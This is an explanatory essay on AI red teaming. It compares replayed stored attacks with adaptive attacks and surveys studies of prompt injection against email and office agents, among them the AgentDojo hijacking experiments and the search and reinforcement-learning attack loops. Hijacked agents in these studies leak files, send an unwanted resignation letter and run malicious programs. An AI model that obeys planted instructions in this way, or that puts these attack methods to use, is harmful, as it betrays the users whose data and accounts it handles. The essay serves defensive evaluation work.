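# Repeatable test cases and realistic attackers in AI red teaming

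## What repeatable tests and realistic attacks are each for

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn how it fails before someone hostile does. The name comes from American Cold War exercises in which a "red team" played the Soviet side, and computer security later adopted it for authorised break-ins. The meaning has narrowed with language models. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from the hacker conference DEF CON that most people there used the phrase to mean testing a model by prompting it, and considered attacks on the surrounding software a separate category. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it more broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour.

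Suppose a company offers an email assistant that can read a user's inbox, draft replies and attach files from the user's cloud drive. A red teamer sends the user an ordinary-looking email with instructions planted in it. When the user later asks for a summary of unread mail, the assistant reads the planted instructions, follows them, and sends private files to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses nearly the same scenario, with tax documents as the files, to explain the risk to OpenAI's browser agent.

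*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a similar problem in a real product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could lead Copilot to leak internal company data, even though it already had a classifier for catching such messages. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5) and fixed it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

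The developers at the imaginary company patch the assistant. They want to know whether the patch will still hold next month, when the underlying model may have changed, and what the next attacker will try. Replaying the red teamer's email after each update is an easy and fairly good way to check the patch. It is nearly useless for predicting the next attack, because the next attacker will write a different email and a passed replay is evidence of little beyond the attacks in the test. Someone has to look for new attacks, but what they find depends on skill, time and luck. If April's red teamer got in and May's did not, the developers cannot tell whether the assistant improved or May's red teamer was unlucky. They therefore need replays to check whether known attacks still fail and red teamers to find new ones.

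### The terms

The email assistant is an agent, a system in which a language model takes a series of actions with tools such as email, files or a browser. The attack on it is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's input to divert it from its task. This injection is indirect because it arrives in material the agent reads. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Usage varies, and NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when the user types the hostile instructions.

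A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants files, can send a few dozen messages, and knows only what the company has published about its product. A disgruntled employee who has read the assistant's internal instructions would require a different threat model and probably a different test.

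In a stored (or static) attack, the tester fixes the text and setting in advance and replays them unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack in response to the system or defence under test.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Somebody or something has to decide which ones did. This is the judge, and it may be a person, a program that searches for a phrase, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a harmful request P and the system's response R and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n attacks and one try at each, the rate is

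A = (J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)) / n

The team wants to know α, the probability that an attack drawn from the threat model succeeds by the true criterion. The paper calls this criterion s and likens it to an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks stated policy. The measured rate A is an estimate of α. When n is small, A can differ from α by chance, and running more attacks reduces that error. More attacks will not help if J often disagrees with s, or if the attacks in the test are not the ones the threat model describes. Chouldechova and colleagues regard these failures of validity as the main problem with published comparisons.

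Teams also need to state what their success rates measure. A team could truthfully report "10%" if 10% of single attempts succeed, or if 10% of attacks succeed at least once in 25 attempts, but these results describe systems in different states.

The email assistant case is easy to judge, because the files either left the account or did not. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is much harder. CSET describes a DEF CON event where participants reported flaws in a single model, and a team of human judges spent the whole weekend assessing the submissions.

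### Regression, exploratory and fuzz testing

Software engineers have had the same two needs for decades. When they fix a bug, it is good practice to write a test that would expose it and to run that test after every later change, because old bugs do come back. These tests form a regression suite, which grows with each bug and can usually run automatically overnight.

Exploratory testing is the opposite approach, in which each result shapes the next test. The software tester Cem Kaner coined the term. Most accounts date it to 1984, though Satisfice dates its first known use in print to 1988. In the definition that Kaner and other testers worked out in 2006, the tester learns about the program, designs tests, runs them and interprets the results in parallel throughout the project.

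In *The Nature of Exploratory Testing*, Kaner (2006) argued that a script determines in advance what the tester will look at, and therefore which bugs the tester will miss. He thought scripts made sense in a factory, where the design is fixed and the same errors recur at known rates, but were close to the worst available practice for judging a design, where the job is to find errors nobody has seen yet. He was openly arguing a side, but the factory comparison is useful because the developers of the email assistant are in both positions. Each update can bring back an old failure and is also a partly new design.

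Kaner's best example is the Telenova, an office telephone system from the 1980s. Every function worked in the laboratory, and the testers had exercised every line and branch of the code. Then a stockbroker's phones began crashing on busy days. Each phone allowed ten calls on hold and had memory for twenty, so the memory could overflow only after a sequence of events that left stale records behind. Nobody had thought to script that sequence. After the repair, Kaner suspected that more bugs like it remained. Telenova built a simulator that exposed many more by generating long chains of random events for a hundred phones, and programmers tried to replicate and fix whatever failed.

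Fuzzing is a similar practice in software security. A program feeds random or partly random input to a target until something crashes. Engineers then fix the fault and keep the input that caused the crash as a permanent regression test, so an open-ended search produces a repeatable case with almost no extra work. Nasr and colleagues write that human ingenuity generally finds the best attacks on computer systems, but they mention fuzzing as an exception because the attack reduces to a fairly simple search.

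### Two assumptions that fail

An input that crashes a program is worth saving as a test because it will crash the same program again, and because a proper fix corrects the underlying fault. With a language model, the same input may not cause the failure again, and a fix may not correct the underlying fault.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), an early paper on regression testing for hosted models, pointed out that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where in theory they should not. It also noted that a provider can change the model behind a service without changing anything the customer sees. So the planted email may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday, and the developers may not know whether the model changed or the output varied by chance. *Strengthening AI Agent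 Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that agents can also vary when they repeat an identical task.

A test result therefore has to be a pass rate over many runs. The DEF CON organisers made entrants show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, since a single bad answer might be a fluke. Machine-learning models also commonly change their answers on individual cases after an update, so one changed result in five hundred is weak evidence that anything has got worse. For this reason, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* proposed defining regression tests at a different granularity from those of ordinary software.

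The other assumption is that a fix removes the flaw. In ordinary code an engineer can often find the faulty line, and correcting it protects against every input that reached it, although many software patches also cover only the case in the bug report. A language model has no such line. The developers can train the model on the planted email, add a warning to its instructions or put a filter in front of it, and any of these may stop that one wording while a paraphrase still gets through. Nasr and colleagues found this with defences that rely on carefully worded instructions, which blocked a fixed set of attacks but failed against new ones. Similarly, NIST found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor but did badly against attacks that red teamers developed for it. The agency attributes the weakness to the design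 of such agents, which combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in a single input.

Some repairs do close the flaw, but they tend to be changes made outside the model. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send attachments to unknown addresses, no email can get files out that way, however it is worded. NIST lists this kind of defence, in which designers assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output and limit what that output can do. An ordinary pass-or-fail regression test is enough to check such a rule.

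### Four properties of a test

A test can have any one of repeatability, reproducibility, coverage and realism without the other three, but a word like "rigorous" makes them easy to confuse.

A test is repeatable if the same team, running it on the same system, gets the same result. Suppose the developers keep the original email in a private folder and replay it a thousand times against an internal build. The success rate barely changes from one batch to the next. But outsiders can't check the result, the test covers only one wording of one attack, and attackers no longer use that wording. Repeatability also doesn't show that the test measures anything useful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", which is a precise but worthless criterion.

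Reproducibility means that another team, working from the description or the code, gets the same result. This is hard to achieve without repeatability, but it is possible when a test records a single verdict. Suppose a published test sends one well-known attack once and records pass or fail, and the attack works about half the time. A team that runs the test twice will often get two different verdicts, but any laboratory that downloads the code and runs it several hundred times will find a success rate of about one half. The success rate is reproducible even though the verdict is not repeatable, but it describes only one old attack that a serious adversary would have dropped.

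Coverage is how much of the relevant range of attacks, targets and harms a test touches. Kaner (2009), in *Exploratory Software Test Automation*, lists it separately from ease of reuse among the qualities of a good test. A generator that sends a million scrambled instructions to every tool the assistant has, once each and without a log, has wide coverage, but nobody can rerun the test and no real attacker works that way. In practice, it is more common for a test to be repeatable but lack coverage. A developer could have perfectly replayed the original version of AgentDojo, an open-source collection of simulated workplaces for testing agents, and learned nothing about whether a hijacked agent would run a malicious program, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger or email phishing links to the user's contacts. NIST had to add tasks for these harms when it took up AgentDojo.

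Realism is how closely a test matches the goals, knowledge, effort and adaptation of the attackers in the threat model. A skilled red teamer runs a realistic test by spending an afternoon attacking the email assistant with a stranger's knowledge and budget, changing approach whenever a message fails. They get the files out by evening and record only that the attack worked. Another red teamer might need a week, or take a different route. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends public contests partly because real adversaries tailor their techniques to the target, and notes that efficiently covering the enormous space of natural-language attacks remains difficult. If the red teamer keeps the successful email, others can repeat the attack but not the search that produced it.

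A stronger attacker is also not necessarily a more realistic one. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. This assumption is standard in security research and reasonable for a company that claims its defence is robust, but it may overstate the danger for a company worried about attackers with few resources, such as strangers with free email accounts.

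### Scripted or creative, automated or human

Kaner argued in 2006 that people can run scripted tests and that computers can support exploratory ones, although people often assume that automated tests are the scripted ones and that creativity comes from humans. He described a skilled designer writing tests for a cheaper tester, who runs them repeatedly and looks only for what the designer specified. That tester is following a script, as is a contractor who pastes attack prompts from a spreadsheet into a chatbot. Kaner also called the Telenova simulator a classic example of exploratory testing, and held that exploration can be as computer-assisted as anything called automation.

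Language models have made automated exploration far more capable. OpenAI trained a model to attack its own browser agent and reports that the model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacking model wrote an email that sat in a user's inbox until the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent then sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. This is the company's account of its own tool, but it is enough to show that a machine can invent attacks. People still have to decide what counts as a failure worth finding, which CSET considers beyond any automation framework. Once developers save the malicious email and replay it against the next version of the agent, it becomes a stored attack with the same narrow coverage as one written by a person.

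## What passing a fixed set of attacks can show

Suppose the developers of the email assistant replay 300 stored attacks against a new version, and every one fails. This result supports some limited claims, but not the stronger one they would like to make to customers, that the assistant is robust to prompt injection.

### The sampling argument

A claim of robustness covers every attack the threat model allows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a strong defence holds against future attacks within the threat model as well as existing ones. The developers have observed only that the 300 attacks in their collection fail, so they need a reason to think the untried ones would fail too. A pollster can generalise from a sample because she picks her respondents at random, but an attacker chooses which attack to send and will prefer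 one outside the 300 if those no longer work. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, so a defender has to show that none can.

The developers could reply that no product meets such a standard, and retreat to the claim that attacks rarely succeed. Statistics can help with that one. Suppose each attack from some source succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attacks from this source all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

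(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 attacks and no successes, the bound is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug companies use it to bound the rate of side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging evidence on drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

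The bound depends on the attacks being independent. If the 300 emails are thirty paraphrases each of ten ideas, and paraphrases of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the developers have something closer to ten cases. For ten cases, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. A 1% success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each email independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, a stranger who sent a hundred would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

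The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to attacks from the same source. Suppose that one attack in 200 from the source succeeds, and that all the successful ones hide their instructions in calendar invitations. The developers then have a 22% chance of drawing 300 attacks and seeing none succeed. An attacker who studies the assistant and notices how it handles calendar invitations will send only those attacks and succeed every time. No number of further clean draws from the source would put a limit on this attacker's success rate. The rule of three does apply to an attacker who picks blindly from the same source, and some real attackers may be close to that.

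An attacker's freedom to choose matters even when all the attacks are known. If one method breaks 40% of cases and another breaks a different 40%, a report that lists the methods separately shows 40% for each, but an attacker who can use either one breaks 80%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks and scoring each case by the attack that did best against it. A team can do this with a stored set, and the only added work is running the attacks.

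### How a set loses its force

Even the 1% bound holds only if the developers built the assistant without reference to the 300 attacks, a condition that is hard to maintain for long.

Training a model on the test cases is the most direct way to make a fixed set of attacks uninformative. A model that has learned to ignore 300 particular emails will pass a test made of those emails, even if it fails on others. In most of machine learning, a model that overfits in this way still gains something, because future inputs resemble past ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that security is different because real attacks are open-ended and will fall outside whatever the developers collected. They report that defences that kept attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. In the image research they cite, training on attacks gave meaningful robustness only when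 the training process kept searching for new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

Tuning does similar damage, even without any training on the cases. Suppose the developers try twenty versions of a filter, each of which lets through 5% of attacks, and test every version on the same 50 attacks. Each version has about an 8% chance of blocking all 50. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 80%. The developers ship that one and report zero successful attacks, but it is no better than the other nineteen. Tuning can also be automated. RPO, a defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, uses an optimiser to find a protective prompt that works against previously generated attacks. New attacks got past it, as they did with the other prompt-based defences in the study.

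Developers can train on a published set of attacks without meaning to, because copies can end up in the web text they use as training data, perhaps alongside discussion of the right response. A later model may then do well on the set partly because it has seen it, and outsiders usually can't tell how much this helped. The obvious remedy is to keep some test cases private. Attackers can also use a published set to learn which methods every developer has already tested, and skip them.

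Software testers call part of this the "pesticide paradox", a term from Boris Beizer's textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. They commonly use it to mean that a script repeated often enough stops finding new bugs. In a 2011 blog post, *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?*, a tester objected that Beizer's actual law is that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method cannot catch. That is a warning against relying on a single method.

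The objection about wording is only half right. A longer extract from the 1990 edition, which textarcana (2011) posted as *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*, includes the corollary "Test suites wear out," which is much closer to the common usage. Beizer explains that programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits and make fewer bugs of the kinds they know about. A suite wears out faster when the feedback is better and the programmers are more responsive, so he says a worn-out suite can be a sign of real improvement. He also warns that a team that doesn't know how worn its suite is may ship a release that it believes is its best tested ever but that then fails badly. Unlike the bugs Beizer was writing about, attackers look for the gaps in a test suite.

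### What happened with image classifiers

Image recognition researchers worked through this argument in practice. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker usually has access to the classifier's internals and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction, checks that the total change is within the permitted limit, and repeats.

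The standard attacks in this field were already more demanding than a stored set, because the attacker ran a fixed algorithm afresh against each classifier and produced new images every time. Even so, defences that survived these algorithms kept failing against attacks designed specifically for them, known as adaptive attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any authors at that time tested their own defences against adaptive attacks.

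Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that a leading conference, ICLR, had accepted for 2018. Seven of them worked, often unintentionally, by spoiling the gradient. Adversarial images still existed, but the usual algorithm could no longer find them. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. The encoding changes in steps rather than smoothly, so it has no useful gradient. The standard attack from the paper that proposed the defence left the classifier 50% accurate when no pixel could change by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues kept the steps when running the classifier but substituted a smooth function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit.

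The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding also shows how training against a weak attack can backfire. The paper that proposed it reported 80% accuracy for a version of the classifier trained on examples from the paper's own attack. Against the new attack, that version managed 30%, while a classifier trained on adversarial images without the encoding managed 47%. This simpler method, adversarial training, was one of two defences in the study whose claims held up.

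Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks by their own authors had risen from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from major conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all thirteen without new techniques. In most cases, the defended classifier was no more robust than an undefended one. A common fault in the original evaluations was to take an attack that had broken an earlier defence and reuse it with little thought about the new one, which turns an adaptive attack into a fixed one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

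*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports the same pattern. AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, succeeded at most 52% of the time against a new defence on a standard set of small images, while an attack adapted to that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to the email assistant. The attackers in these studies could see everything inside the classifier, which a stranger sending emails cannot. They also had reliable search algorithms that needed little compute, whereas Nasr and colleagues find that automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of compute and often do worse than skilled people. The image studies are therefore poor evidence about how often a stranger would succeed, but they do give good reason to distrust the inference that a system is robust if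 it survives the standard attacks. That inference failed repeatedly, even when competent researchers made it and reviewers accepted it.

### The case for fixed sets

A fixed set is still necessary, because a test that changes with every target cannot show which target is stronger. If one team of attackers breaks product A in a day and another breaks product B in a week, B may be stronger, or its attackers may have been slower. Nasr and colleagues faced this problem because the defences they attacked had no common evaluation procedure. They followed the procedure in each defence's original paper, and they warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable. A buyer choosing between two assistants, or a developer choosing between two versions of one, needs to test both with the same attacks.

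Using the same cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version of the assistant fails on 30 attacks out of 300 and the new version on 45. If the developers had used a fresh random sample for each version, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 6% of the time between equally good versions, and they could reasonably dismiss it. But suppose they used the same 300 attacks, and the new version failed on the original 30 plus 15 more. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 15 would go in the same direction only about once in 16,000 comparisons. This calculation assumes that each attack's outcome is stable, so with a language model the developers would need to run each attack many times.

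Passing a regression suite shows that certain known failures have not come back. This result concerns S rather than T, and the developers can check S in full, so the sampling argument doesn't apply. The result matters because anyone can copy a published attack, and a product that still falls to last year's attacks is open to people with no skill. Nasr and colleagues similarly defend detectors that their own attacks defeated, because these can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

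A failed test also supports a much stronger conclusion than a passed one. Replaying stored attacks takes very little effort, and a single attack that works refutes a claim of robustness in a way anyone can verify. It makes little sense to have a skilled red teamer spend a week on a system that still fails this test.

A common test treats companies alike only if they have all had the same exposure to it. A company that trained on the set will outrank one that did not, and the ranking will be accurate for those 300 attacks but possibly for nothing else. One way to reduce this problem is to standardise the harmful requests instead of the attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes JailbreakBench, an open benchmark with 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Researchers can run different attack methods on the same requests and report the success rates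 according to one judge. This keeps the results partly comparable while allowing the attacks to improve.

### When a search finds nothing

Defenders of fixed sets also reply that an open-ended attack that finds nothing proves little either, because the red teamer may have been tired, unskilled or looking in the wrong place. They argue that a clean replay at least shows that the system withstood those particular attacks.

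Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already survived an adaptive attack by their own authors. A year earlier, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, and put much of the blame on the difficulty of evaluating security. Attack code can also have bugs. Nasr and colleagues accept that testing can never prove a defence robust and can at most fail to break it. Medicine has the same problem when researchers observe no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

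An unsuccessful search for flaws is stronger evidence that none exist when the attacker had a better chance of finding one. Suppose the developers think it 90% likely that the assistant has an exploitable flaw, and a red teamer searches and finds nothing. If the red teamer had a 10% chance of finding such a flaw if it existed, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a flaw drops only to 89%. If that chance was 90%, the probability drops to 47%. Now suppose the developers instead replay 300 emails on which they have trained the assistant, and none of the attacks succeeds. The assistant would almost certainly pass whether or not other flaws remained, so the probability stays at about 90%. A search by an attacker with little chance of finding a flaw can therefore be nearly as uninformative as a clean replay.

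Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack isn't working properly. One is that an attacker who can see inside the classifier does worse than one who can't. Another is that an attacker doesn't always succeed even with no limit on how much they can change the image. The thermometer-encoding paper's own results showed the first sign. Images made without access to the defended classifier cut its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%.

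*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. The researchers build a copy of the defence that is as close as possible to the original, plant an adversarial example in it, and run the same attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original is weak evidence that the original is robust.

The company could do the same with its email assistant by giving the red team a second copy with one protection secretly removed and seeing whether they notice. If they don't, their clean report on the real product is weak evidence that it is secure. Finding the gap would show that they can find that kind of flaw, but the flaws that remain in the real product may be harder to find.

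## Experiments comparing stored attacks with attacks adapted to the target

The image-classifier studies don't show how much adaptation would help a stranger who can only send emails to an assistant. Several teams have since measured the effect of adaptation on language models by changing only the attacker while keeping the system and its tasks the same. Adapted attacks usually succeeded more often than stored ones, but the gap ranged from a few percentage points to more than ninety, and some defences withstood the adapted attacks.

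### The CAISI agent-hijacking experiment

Most of these experiments use the environment introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent has tools for reading and changing data in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace. Each test case pairs a task from the user, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The attacker's text is placed where the agent would normally find outside material, such as the body of an email. Afterwards a program checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money was transferred or a message was sent, so nobody has to judge the agent's wording. AgentDojo also includes ready-made attacks, which its developers called relatively simple. Later studies usually use one of these as their stored attack, a hand-written template written to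 look like an important message from the user.

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an AgentDojo experiment it ran with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The red teamers developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack did so in 81%.

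Holding back some tasks makes it unlikely that the red teamers had only found wording that suited a few particular tasks. The team developed the new attacks only for the office setting, but the attacks also worked in the bank, travel agency and Slack settings. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the setting.

By the time CAISI measured it, the attack with the 81% rate was also a stored attack that a tester could replay against the next model. People had written it while probing this particular model, unlike the attack with the 11% rate. The experiment therefore shows how badly attacks written for older models can understate the risk to a new one, but it is not a reason to stop replaying attacks. CAISI did not report how many people worked on the improved attack or for how long, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the improvement was to get.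 The model is also two years old, so the 81% rate is not an estimate for any current Claude.

CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately. Their success rates averaged 57% but varied widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked, and this is among the most damaging outcomes because the attacker can then run anything on the user's computer. Stealing a large amount of the user's data worked much less often, though one success would matter more than getting the agent to send many innocuous emails to a stranger. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because an agent can ignore an instruction on one run and follow it on the next.

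### The loop behind an adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues argue that most adaptive attacks on language models share one structure. The attacker proposes a candidate text, scores how close it came to the goal, selects the candidates worth keeping, and updates the method for producing the next ones. A person attacking the email assistant might notice that it ignores a blunt command but repeats part of a politer one in its summary, then base the next email on the politer command.

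The team ran this loop in four forms. Gradient-based attacks work much as they do on image classifiers, but change wording instead of pixels, and they need access to the model's internals. They are unreliable on text, where small changes can have large and unpredictable effects, and the team used them against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning form, a language model writes the attacks and is trained to produce more texts like the high-scoring ones. It got five tries per session and 32 sessions per case. In the search form, the attacking model stays unchanged. A program keeps a pool of past attempts and, at each step, shows the model some of them with their scores and asks for better versions. In the fourth form, a person writes the attacks.

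Attempts in an automated search are hard to score. Recording only success or failure doesn't help the search improve until an attempt succeeds, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. An automated attacker will also exploit flaws in the scoring as readily as flaws in the defence. One attacker, meant to make a model print a certain phrase, learned that repeating the phrase many times raised its score, though this did not show any weakness in the defence. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand for such errors.

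### Twelve defences under both kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the twelve add wording to the prompt. RPO, the optimised protective prompt, is meant to stop jailbreaks, but the reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time. The other two, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Stored injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions,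 the success rate rose from 2% with stored attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that scan for planted instructions, still failed in 71% of cases.

The full results vary more than these pairs suggest. The 1% figure came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the stored attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stored attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so even the stored test showed that Spotlighting did little for that model. For two of the four models, the table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack worked. There were about 80 scenarios, and the search could make up to 800 queries in each.

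| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

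On GPT-5 Mini the stored attack always failed, so its results were the same with a useful defence, a useless one or none. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in just under half with Spotlighting or PIGuard, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences added no robustness, which fits the Gemini results better than it fits Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. They ran one search per scenario and report high variance between runs, so part of Spotlighting's 28-point drop may be due to chance. They also expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

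### People against automated search

The human attacks came from a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote text that the agent would encounter, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was running. On 29 scenarios also used to test the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% and the stored attack in none.

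The 100% is the participants' combined result, so it compares the best attempt from possibly hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the search's result considerably. They also note that participants spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

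The same competition looks very different when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. In one challenge that combined GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded, though that still means at least one participant beat the defense. In another, 44% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, compared with 29% against the undefended model. This is only weak evidence that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable, because the submissions came from whoever chose to enter, and the two groups could differ in skill or persistence.

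### Attackers with fewer advantages

Some of the gap in these experiments comes from a difference in effort. The stored template supplied only one text per scenario, while the search could make up to 800 queries. The median number of queries before the search's first success was 13 against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini. The search also tailored its text to each scenario and had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending emails would not have. Nasr and colleagues set no realistic limit on resources, so their results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

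*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker far fewer resources. The attacker, a language model, saw only how often each text had succeeded. It did not know which defence was running or what the user would ask, so one text had to work across several requests, and it had six rounds to improve that text. The stored attack never got past PIGuard, while the adapted one succeeded in 28% of cases on an agent running GPT-4o-mini and in 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues measured 71% against the same filter, but with another model and a partly different set of tasks, so the attacker's resources explain only some of the difference. All three figures show that attacks can get past PIGuard, despite the stored attack's result of zero, but a company deciding whether to accept the risk would treat 5% and 71% very differently.

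When Ma and colleagues told the attacker why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's scores, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 28% to 23%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent ignored. Doubling the number of rounds raised success only to 31%. The test covered only one filter and one fairly old model, but it suggests that access to the filters' scores may not have inflated the earlier results by much.

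The user's request mattered more. When the user specified everything, the adapted attack got past PIGuard 17% of the time. When the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, though only 24 test cases were of this kind. In such cases, an attacker can write the malicious request as ordinary data, such as payment details on a bill, so a filter looking for commands has no command to detect.

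*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a smaller gap than Nasr and colleagues did. Counting only the strongest attack of each kind against each defence, the average success rate on the small model Qwen3-4B was 22% for stored attacks and 42% for adaptive ones. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was about 12 percentage points.

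The choice of adaptive attack makes a large difference too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient method with a search in which one language model writes attacks and another scores them. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded 24% of the time and the search 45%, even though the gradient method had full access to the model. Attacks optimised on one group of tasks also worked on unseen tasks and in other settings, much as CAISI's had. But attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, while a search run directly against GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time. A developer who tests a leading model with attacks borrowed from smaller ones may therefore see no attacks succeed, mostly because the attacks were developed on other models.

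A failed adaptive attack can be equally uninformative. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes a test with an automated attacker whose score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, leaving it no partial success to improve on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against stored attacks. Another defence, Data Sentinel, would have seemed strong if Nasr and colleagues had stopped their test early. Their attacker did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked.

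### Defences that held

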